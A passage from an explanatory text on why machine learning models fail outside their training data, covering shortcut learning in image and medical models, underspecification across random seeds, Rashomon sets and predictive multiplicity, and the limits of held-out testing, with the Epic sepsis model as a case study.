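Shah and colleagues produced a result very close to this example. They gave networks one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several seven-banded features that each allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95% on held-out data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not help. The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions without learning the better rule. A developer who saw the held-out score could easily conclude that 5% of the cases were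 too noisy to predict.

Researchers usually expose such a failure by dividing the test cases into groups and reporting worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the background rule above, it is 0%. Waterbirds is a standard dataset for this test. Its training pictures show land birds mainly on land and water birds mainly on water, and its test pictures include birds on the opposite background. The table gives results from *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) for an ordinary network and for one with a frozen part of a language model inserted before its final layer.

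| Test group | Ordinary network | With language model part |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 95.29% | 96.68% |
| Water birds on water | 76.95% | 86.84% |
| Land birds on water | 40.77% | 46.13% |
| Water birds on land | 12.53% | 20.16% |
| All test pictures | 62.60% | 65.22% |

The ordinary network's accuracy is 12.53% on its worst group, water birds on land. The background does not explain all of the errors, because the network also misses almost a quarter of the water birds on water. Putting water birds on land lowers accuracy by 64 points, and putting land birds on water lowers it by 55. The network must have used other cues besides the background, because otherwise it would have got every bird on the opposite background wrong.

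High average accuracy can hide a large failure on a rare group. *Gradient Starvation* reports that a network trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities was 94.61% accurate on average but only 40.35% accurate on blond men. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training photographs, or 0.85%, showed blond men. In test data with the same proportions, getting all of them wrong would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point. A modified loss raised accuracy on blond men to 83.24% with the same training photographs, so the photographs contained enough information to classify their hair color much more accurately.

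### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Medical images offer many shortcuts, because a scan carries traces of where and how it was made. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

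Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together. On new patients from the same two places, its AUC was 0.931. On Mount Sinai patients alone it was 0.805, and on NIH patients alone 0.733. The combined figure is higher than both because it includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. Most pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and most healthy ones from NIH, so a model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. They confirmed this with a trivial model that ignored the images and gave every patient the average risk for their hospital. It had an AUC of 0.861.

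The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but it did not depend on them, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

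None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so the researchers tested it with five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Each set had 5% pneumonia overall, but the sets differed in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia in the training data, the network scored higher on new patients from the same hospitals but did not improve in Indiana.

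The design is strong because only the division of cases changed. The Indiana figures are less certain because that dataset contained just 39 cases of pneumonia. The original network's AUC fell from 0.931 on held-out cases to 0.815 in Indiana, but that was no worse than the Indiana scores of networks trained on one hospital alone (0.725 and 0.756). So pooling the hospitals may not have damaged the model, but it made the held-out result a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere.

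Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the visual differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

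### COVID-19 X-rays and ink on the skin

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so any difference between the collections was a perfect clue to the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

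Their networks did very well on held-out images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on outside data, even though those images all came from a single region.

DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this fall. Simpler models had the same problem. The meaning of a positive label also differed, because the Spanish patients had tested positive in the laboratory but did not always have visible signs in their lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen such signs.

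DeGrave and colleagues then altered the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the positive and negative collections were positioned differently. The networks may also have used real signs of disease, since some of the highlighted regions were in the lungs, but the researchers conclude that these signs account for only a minority of the performance.

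They also found that some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images, so if these are correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a model can use them and still pass a test on outside data.

Careful collection can remove particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four COVID-19 X-ray datasets for cues in sharpness and contrast. It found them only in the one assembled by computer scientists, not in the three assembled by medical professionals. One of those three was among the Spanish sources that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The findings are compatible because they had combined it with negative images from another collection, and because a dataset without one kind of cue can still contain others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest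 Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models.

Skin images can contain a similar cue, because doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues compared images of the same moles with and without ink, and found that a commercial network gave harmless moles higher melanoma scores when the ink was visible. Ink had presumably appeared more often beside dangerous moles than harmless ones in the training images.

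### Recent findings on vision models

Gowda and colleagues also tested networks on photographs in which blond hair was associated with women and darker hair with men. The ordinary network was right about 94.71% of the men without blond hair but only 27.74% of the women without it. Inserting part of a language model raised the figure for these women to 53.84%. On a harder set, in which each category of object had its own colour tint during training, it raised accuracy only from 16.45% to 18.51%, where guessing gives 10%.

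These were fairly small networks trained for the experiment. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on a huge number of captioned images. They argue that accurate models often depend on one dominant part of an object. A person can recognise a swan by its head, neck or wings, but a network may mistake it for another bird when its head is covered.

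Chen and colleagues found the image regions that each prediction depended on, covered them and added the altered pictures to the training data. They report gains for CLIP of 5.70% on ordinary photographs and 18.04% on artistic renderings of objects. The larger gain on unfamiliar pictures suggests that the original model had not learned some useful cues, although covering parts of an image may also help for other reasons. The cue that causes starvation here is not spurious, because a swan's head is a real part of a swan.

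### Is "shortcut" only a name for rules we didn't want?

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". One could argue, then, that a shortcut is not really an error. The network that sorted stars and moons by location classified its training pictures correctly, and the researchers never conveyed that they intended a different task.

This is a fair point about who is responsible, but anyone who uses that network on stars in other places will still get wrong answers about half the time.

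Context is often a useful cue, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with using it. Cows do stand on grass, and someone who sees a blurred brown shape in a meadow is right to guess that it is a cow. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people's judgements suffer much less than models' when the context is missing. On this view, a model can use the grass as a cue, provided that it can also recognise the cow without it.

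In the pneumonia case, whether the hospital is a useful cue depends on how the model will be used. A third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred of the NIH ones. If the model will serve only those two places and the rates hold, the hospital is legitimate evidence about a patient's risk. But it cannot help a radiologist decide which of two patients at the same hospital is ill, and it can mislead at a third hospital.

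A cue can also be reliable everywhere and still be useless. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube will identify many collapsed lungs at any hospital, but only in patients whose doctors already know about the collapse. In an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patients yet, it could miss the cases that matter. The ink is similar, since it records a suspicion the doctor already has. And if a COVID-19 model infers a patient's sex from the X-ray, a doctor who has already taken sex into account may count it twice.

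Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Once its developers have stated that, the question is factual, and we can ask whether the cue will still accompany the right answer where the model is used and whether it gives the user new information. But developers often cannot state the intended rule in full, which is why they turned to machine learning. Human judgement is not always the right standard either, because in medicine we may want a model to notice things that doctors miss. If a network finds a faint pattern in X-rays that no radiologist knows about, the pattern could be a trace of the scanner or an early sign of disease.

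## How one training procedure yields many equally accurate models

The bank in the earlier example ran its training program twice and got two models with the same AUC but very different estimates for people with almost no credit history. Neither run contained a mistake. The program searched for a model with low loss on past loans, and many such models exist.

Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues define it, has a simple form in symbols. Let R(f) be the held-out risk of a predictor f, and R* the lowest risk among the predictors that the pipeline can return. The pipeline has no way to choose between predictors that satisfy

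R(f) ≤ R* + ε

where ε is a difference too small for the developers to care about. This does no harm if all of these predictors behave alike in use. It matters when their risks on the data met in use, or on some group of people within those data, are far apart.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The bank wanted sensible estimates for people with short credit histories, but nothing in its training or testing required them. A training run could still produce a model that gave such estimates, but only by luck.

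### An epidemic model with two unknowns

Underspecification can occur in a model with only two parameters. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease when everyone else is susceptible, and D is the average number of days an infection lasts.

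At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation for infections becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

The number of infected people therefore grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A disease with β = 0.30 that lasts 5 days grows at 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 a day. So does one with β = 0.15 that lasts 20 days, since 0.15 − 0.05 is also 0.10. If a city of one million people has 100 infections on day 0, both versions predict about 270 on day 10 and 740 on day 20. A developer who fitted the model to case counts from some of these days and tested it on the others would find no difference between the two versions.

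The two versions imply very different epidemics. The basic reproduction number, R₀ = βD, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. It is 1.5 for the short illness and 3 for the long one. To find the peak, divide the equation for I by the equation for S, which removes time:

dI/dS = −1 + N/(R₀S)

Integrating from the start of the epidemic, when S/N is about 1 and I/N is about 0, gives

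I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/R₀

Infections stop rising when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/R₀. Substituting this value gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

| Duration D | β | Early growth per day | R₀ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 10 days | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 15% |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 0.10 | 3 | 30% |

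In the city of one million, the peak is about 63,000 people infected at once in one version and 300,000 in the other. Hospital planners need to know which to expect, but the early counts fit both versions equally well, along with every other pair of β and D for which β − 1/D is 0.10. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on something other than these counts, such as the starting values for its search.

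More early counts would only measure the growth rate of 0.10 more precisely. Later counts would distinguish the versions, because growth slows at a different time in each, but by then the hospital would have lost much of the warning it wanted. It would do better to find out how long patients stay infectious, which is D. The hospital can then calculate β from D and the growth rate.

### When the best model is itself the wrong one

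D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the training data don't match the conditions of use and the model that does best on those data must rely on the bad cue. The coloured digits from *Gradient Starvation* are an example, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. Any pipeline that rewards accuracy on such data will produce models that rely on colour, however many times developers run it.

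With underspecification, a good model scores as well on the held-out test as a bad one, so the pipeline could have returned the good one. Developers may be able to fix this by adding a requirement that only the good model meets. In a structural failure, the good model scores worse than the bad one on the held-out test, so developers have to change the data or the objective.

The two kinds of failure look different when developers train several models in the same way and give them stress tests, which are cases built to check a requirement that held-out accuracy doesn't measure. If all the models get worse by about the same amount, the cause may be structural. If their held-out scores were equal but their stress-test scores differ widely, the pipeline is underspecified. A fall in the average score alone is not evidence of underspecification, and a pipeline can be underspecified even if the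 average hardly falls. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained showed both patterns, since even the best of them did poorly on the swapped sentences and their scores differed widely.

A uniform drop in accuracy across retrained models doesn't prove that the cause is structural, though. If a developer retrained the networks of Shah and colleagues, every copy would probably rely on the simple feature and fail in the same way, even though a model that used the banded features could also be perfectly accurate.

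*Predicting Is Not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for looking for such neglected models. The method trains several models at once, with one constraint that makes them rely on different features, most of which standard training misses. A second constraint limits the differences between the models to variation that realistic inputs could show. Without it, the models could satisfy the first constraint by reacting to meaningless noise. The number of models that can be trained this way measures how underspecified the task is. By this measure, classifying the pictures of a digit above a vehicle is underspecified, even though ordinary training always produces a model that relies on the digit.

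### Retraining with a different random seed

In their main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the random choices in training. They confirmed that the resulting models scored practically the same on the ordinary held-out test, and then compared them on a stress test.

The researchers varied the random seed because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. If a property of the model changes with the seed, the developers' decisions did not determine that property. The experiment probably understates the problem, because it held fixed other arbitrary influences that D'Amour and Heller name, including the hardware.

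The largest demonstration used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Fifty copies of the network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains versions of the same photographs with common kinds of damage, such as pixelation, motion blur and changes in contrast or brightness. On some of these versions, the standard deviation was more than ten times as large.

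A copy that did well on one kind of damage did not necessarily do well on another. D'Amour and Heller illustrate this by following one arbitrarily chosen copy across the tests. So a developer who picks the copy that handles blur best can't assume it also handles pixelation well, and would need a separate test for each requirement.

The effect persisted with more data. The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger network trained first on 300 million images and then on ImageNet. They varied the seed only in the later stage, and the copies again differed much more on damaged photographs than on clean ones.

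They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. All ten performed about equally well on held-out photographs, but their results diverged on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. A clinic using that type of camera could therefore get a good model or a poor one, depending on the seed used in training. A network for recognising skin conditions performed consistently across seeds for patients overall, but less consistently within groups of patients with particular skin types.

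In models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, the random seed influenced how much the model relied on physiological signals, such as laboratory values, versus operational ones, which reflect how the hospital runs. A hospital can suddenly change its routines, for example by taking blood at a different time of day, even if its patients' kidney health stays the same. Two models that give similar predictions today could then give quite different ones.

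The language experiments used models built on BERT. A model can interpret some sentences correctly without assuming anything about which jobs men and women do, but it may use such assumptions anyway. D'Amour and colleagues found that the strength of this tendency depended on the random seed. A company that checked one version for gendered associations would therefore have to check again after retraining, even if its code and data had not changed.

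### One thousand genetic scores

The last example, a polygenic risk score, doesn't involve a neural network. It predicts a medical outcome by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so two of them can predict the outcome almost equally well, and the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

A small calculation shows why this matters elsewhere. Suppose variants x₁ and x₂ always occur together in the population used for training, and the correct score there is equal to their shared value. The model

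score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

gives the right answer there for every pair of weights that add up to 1. The pair (1, 0) works as well as (0, 1). If only x₁ affects the disease, and in another population some people have x₂ without x₁, the score with weights (0, 1) will be wrong for those people and the score with weights (1, 0) will be right.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such scores and compared how well each predicted in two populations. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. Choosing the best score in one population therefore did little to help find a good one for the other.

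A low correlation is partly to be expected. If 1,000 scores are almost equally good in the first population, their order depends on chance variation in the data and can't predict much. Whatever the cause of the low correlation, the developer can't use the ordinary test to tell which score will work elsewhere.

### How much of the spread is chance

A wide spread on a stress test does not always mean that the models differ. Stress tests often have few examples, and with few examples even equally good models get different scores. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy, but on 10% of patients one is right and the other wrong. The measured difference in their accuracy then has a standard deviation of about

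√(0.10/n)

where n is the number of patients. With 10,000 patients this is 0.3 percentage points, and with 300 it is 1.8. A spread six times as wide in a small subgroup could therefore be pure sampling noise.

Sampling noise can't explain the ImageNet result. The standard test set has 50,000 photographs, and ImageNet-C uses damaged versions of the same ones. With that many photographs, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most about 0.22 percentage points, while the spread on the worst kinds of damage was more than 1.1 points.

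The medical results need more care because the groups are smaller. D'Amour and colleagues found that sampling noise could explain some of the spread, but not the result for the unseen camera. For that camera, D'Amour and Heller report that the retinal models varied more than standard tests would suggest. The skin results are weaker evidence because dividing patients by skin type leaves some groups with few cases.

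The number of models also limits what a comparison can show. A standard deviation estimated from ten models is uncertain by roughly a quarter of its value, compared with a tenth for fifty models. Ten retinal models are enough to detect a large effect, but too few to estimate how bad the worst model from that pipeline might be.

### Rashomon sets

Statisticians had noticed long before this work that different models can fit the same data equally well. In 2001 Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Later researchers defined the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose loss is within a margin ε of the best one:

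Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

where F is the class of models, L the loss and L* the lowest loss in the class.

A Rashomon set is nearly the same as the set of models that an underspecified pipeline can return, but it is defined for a class of models and a dataset, and it includes models that no ordinary training run would find. The network that ignored the digit and recognised the vehicle would be in the Rashomon set, although standard training never returned it. Underspecification concerns which models a particular pipeline can return and whether the differences between them matter in use.

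Researchers can describe the whole Rashomon set, the set of all good models, only for simple model classes. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that for linear models fitted by least squares, the set is an ellipsoid around the best solution. Algorithms can enumerate the set for small decision trees. This is generally infeasible for neural networks, so researchers train a pool of models and keep the good ones. The resulting empirical Rashomon set is incomplete because it leaves out every good model that the training runs did not reach.

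The size of the Rashomon set depends partly on the data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, describe earlier research in which noisier datasets tended to have larger sets. When outcomes are hard to predict, even the best possible model makes many errors, and many other models come close to its accuracy.

### Equal accuracy and different decisions

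Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If model f has an error rate of e₁ and model g one of e₂, then

share of cases on which they disagree ≤ e₁ + e₂

because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they give different answers. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of cases. If each is 85% accurate, they can disagree on up to 30%, and an accuracy score gives no indication of whether they do.

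A loan applicant's result can therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the bank happened to release. Haghighat and colleagues note that other researchers have called this a "crisis of justifiability", because a rejected applicant can fairly ask why the bank did not use the model that would have approved the loan.

One measure of the problem is ambiguity, the share of cases for which at least two models in the set give different answers. Adding a model to the set can't lower it, so a set of 100 models will usually have a higher ambiguity than a set of ten from the same pipeline. A high ambiguity doesn't mean that a typical pair of models disagrees often, because even one unusual model can raise it.

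Apicella and colleagues tested which random choices in training cause the disagreement. They trained pools of 100 networks on five standard datasets and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In a fourth kind of pool they varied all three. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation in percentage points for two of the datasets, with the networks trained on 32 examples at a time.

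| What varied between runs | Spoken letters (ISOLET) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 86.7 ± 0.3 |
| Order of examples | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 |
| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 86.8 ± 0.3 |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 86.7 ± 0.4 |

On the spoken letters and the two other non-image datasets, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon set, because the accuracies were more spread out and fewer models came close to the best. Yet the models in these smaller sets often disagreed more about individual cases. A smaller set normally has lower ambiguity, so varying the starting weights must have produced models that differ more. A developer therefore can't judge how much near-optimal models disagree from how many there are.

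The researchers also compared pairs of models that gave the same answer for the same input. They used four methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to an answer, and measured what share of the top features the two models had in common. On the non-image datasets, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights differed. So two models can agree on a case for apparently different reasons, and this agreement may not last when the inputs change. Apicella and colleagues warn that these methods do not establish what a network computes, so the evidence is only suggestive.

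### A choice of optimiser that the test score hides

The seed is an arbitrary choice, but some deliberate choices also turn out to have little effect on the score. One is the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested how the optimiser influences forecasts of volatility (how much a share's price moves). They trained four kinds of network with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), each combination 13 times, and tested them on 564,795 held-out observations of large US companies.

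The twelve combinations had similar average errors, and 59 of the 66 pairs showed no statistically significant difference. This does not prove that the errors were equal. Typical errors were about 0.58, and the researchers could confirm that the average errors were within 0.005 of each other for 31 pairs and within 0.001 for none. A traditional linear model had a lower average error than all twelve.

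To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the seed, Cortesi and colleagues measured the distance between two models' predictions on the same observations:

D(f, g) = √( average of (f(x) − g(x))² )

They then gave different optimisers the same starting weights and the same order of examples. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs with a single optimiser. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the size of the errors differed by less than 0.7%.

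These disagreements are modest, since all the models were wrong by much more than they differed from each other, but they still affected decisions. When the researchers used the forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios, the amount of trading differed by up to 58% between models with similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs. An investor who chose a model by its forecast error could therefore pay considerably more in trading costs than necessary.

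The study did not stress-test the models, so it shows that they are different functions but not that any would fail in a changed market. It does suggest that retraining with new seeds reveals only some of the variation a pipeline allows. A team that always uses the same optimiser could find little variation between seeds and wrongly conclude that the data determined the model's behaviour.

### Making the models agree

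Haghighat and colleagues try to remove the disagreement between models. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, relies on the fact that if two models give clearly different probabilities for the same group of cases, at least one must be wrong about that group, and known outcomes can indicate which.

Suppose one model gives a group of 200 past applicants a 10% chance of default and another gives them 30%. If 54 of them (27%) defaulted, the model that predicted 10% is further from the observed rate, and its Brier score is 0.226, compared with 0.198 for the other. The method moves the worse model's predictions towards both the observed outcomes and the average prediction of all the models. It then applies the same correction to new applicants on whom the two models disagree in the same direction, and repeats the process with the next pair of models that disagree widely.

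A bias that all the models share doesn't make them disagree, so this method can't detect it. Local patching is meant to help with this. For each new case, it finds similar cases with known outcomes and checks whether a model's predictions for them are mostly too high or mostly too low. If so, it shifts the model's prediction for the new case, but only if the same shift would not make the predictions for the similar cases worse.

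A further method, outlier correction, reverses training labels that contradict a confident average prediction from the models, on the view that these labels are probably errors that make the models disagree. This is risky when an example is unusual but correctly labelled. If nearly all of the models wrongly predict that students will repay their loans, the students who defaulted will look like outliers, and reversing their labels removes the only evidence of the mistake. Haghighat and colleagues found that outlier correction did not consistently reduce disagreement by itself, and they recommend it mainly as preparation for the other two methods.

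In experiments on several datasets, pairwise reconciliation often brought the measures of disagreement close to zero, while accuracy stayed competitive. This helps a bank that has to justify its decisions, because an applicant's result depends less on which model the bank chose. Developers can also use the corrected predictions to train one simple model that people can inspect.

Agreement of this kind is only as reliable as the outcomes used to reach it. The corrections come from held-out cases that resemble the training data, so they can resolve disagreements only about the kinds of applicants the bank already knows. The bank's two models differed on applicants of whom it has almost no records, so the corrections can't determine which model is right about them.

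Developers may also have reason to keep the disagreement, or at least to examine it before removing it. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that a varied set of equally accurate models lets developers choose one that is fairer, more robust or easier to understand, with little loss of accuracy. Disagreement between models can also be a sign that an individual prediction is unreliable. If the bank had compared its two models on a few hundred student applications, it would have seen the conflict before lending any money, even without knowing which model was right.

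Developers need information besides the held-out score to choose well from such a set. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* argues that, without further assumptions, this score can't identify the model that will do best on data from a different distribution. In the epidemic example, the extra information was the length of the illness, which doctors could measure. For the bank, it might be repayment records from another lender that already serves students.

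## Why held-out tests and benchmarks miss these failures

How precisely a held-out test measures accuracy on its own distribution depends on the number of examples. Suppose a model classifies 95% of 10,000 test examples correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.95 ± 0.004

or from 94.6% to 95.4%. With a million test examples, the interval shrinks to about 0.04 percentage points either way.

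The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which examples were sampled, not for a change in the distribution. It would be just as narrow for the bird classifier that relied on the background and fell to 50% accuracy in use.

Even for the old distribution, the formula assumes the examples are independent. If the 10,000 examples are X-rays of 2,000 patients, five of each, the model will tend to get all five right or all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same patient, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval widens to 0.7 points either way.

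*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing a model outside its training distribution is harder than testing within it, because someone must first choose which shift to test for and then find or construct data that contain it.

### How each failure gets past the test

Concept drift escapes because all of the test examples predate it, as the bank's 200,000 loans predated the jump in interest rates.

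A held-out test misses a shortcut because a random split puts the same cue in both the training and test sets. If the background matches the bird in 95% of 50,000 photographs, it will match in about 95% of a random fifth of them, give or take 0.4 points. A model that relies on the background therefore scores about the same in training and testing. Similar scores rule out only overfitting, though developers often take them as a sign that the model has learned something general.

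With underspecification, the models are equally accurate on the old distribution, so they will usually score the same on a fresh sample from it. A very large test might separate them by a few hundredths of a point, but the higher score would go to the model that is slightly better on common cases, which may not be the one with sensible estimates for student borrowers.

### What an average hides

The blond men in the celebrity photographs were too rare for errors on them to lower the average accuracy much, and a drop that small is also hard to tell from chance. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on every group, and a second version is equally accurate except on one group that makes up 1% of cases, where it is right only half the time. The second version's overall accuracy is 94.55%. That 0.45-point drop is about the size of the sampling error in a test of 10,000 examples.

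They would notice if they scored the group separately. The test set contains only about 100 of its members, so an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a drop to 50%, but not to tell 95% from 92%. They would also need to know which group to check and to have recorded who belongs to it.

Even among datasets built to study distribution shift, Yu and colleagues distinguish those that concentrate on performance in the worst group from those that mainly report average performance over all test cases.

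### Leakage and repeated use of a test set

Leakage happens when information about the test answers reaches the model. Suppose a developer has five X-rays from each of the 2,000 patients and puts a random fifth of the images in the test set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so almost every test image shows a patient who also appears in the training set. If the model can recognise the patient, it can repeat the diagnosis from training. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this.

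Another form of leakage, label leakage, remains even when the data are split by patient. It occurs when the inputs include a consequence of what the model is supposed to predict, such as a chest tube in an X-ray used to detect a collapsed lung, or an order for antibiotics in records used to predict an infection.

Scores also become too high when developers choose a model by its score on the test set and then report that score. Suppose a team trains 100 versions with independent errors, each with a true accuracy of 95%. The best of them will score about 95.5% on 10,000 examples by luck alone, and about 96.7% on 1,000. Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. The usual remedy is to choose the model on one held-out set, often called a validation set, and measure its accuracy on another. This removes the bias from choosing, but both sets still come from the old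 distribution.

Research on distribution shift has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues warn of "oracle" model selection, in which researchers select a model using labelled data from the new distribution. A hospital that buys a model before it has any such data can't select one this way.

### Random, by-time and by-site splits

Developers can split their data by place or by time instead of at random. These splits match the two kinds of variation that Guan and colleagues distinguish, between places and over time within one place.

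| Split | Test cases | What the score estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random part of all records | Performance on more cases from the same places and years | Any difference between old and new data |
| By time | The most recent records | Performance soon after training | Later changes, and shortcuts that still work in the test period |
| By site | All records from some hospitals or branches | Performance at a new place | Later changes, and shortcuts that work at every site |

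A by-time split is the only one of these that imitates deployment, where a model always predicts cases later than those it learned from. If the bank had trained on loans up to one year and tested on the next, it would have seen how much accuracy the model lost over a year. That loss is a useful guide to the following year if similar changes occur, but a poor one if interest rates jump. The bank will also want to retrain on the newest loans before release, so the model it releases will differ slightly from the one it tested.

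Splitting the data by hospital would have exposed much of what the pneumonia networks had learned about hospitals. It can't catch every shortcut, because some cues, such as a patient's sex, may work at the new hospital too, as DeGrave and colleagues found. The number of hospitals matters more than the number of patients. Testing on 50,000 patients from one left-out hospital gives a precise measure of performance there, but that hospital is only one example of what a new hospital might be like.

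### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

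In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of the development data. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the hospitalisations with alerts, 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

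The gap between 0.63 and 0.76 is far too large to be chance, and much of it probably comes from how each side defined sepsis and which scores it counted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores from after that point. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. The two evaluations also covered different places and years, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed.

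Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

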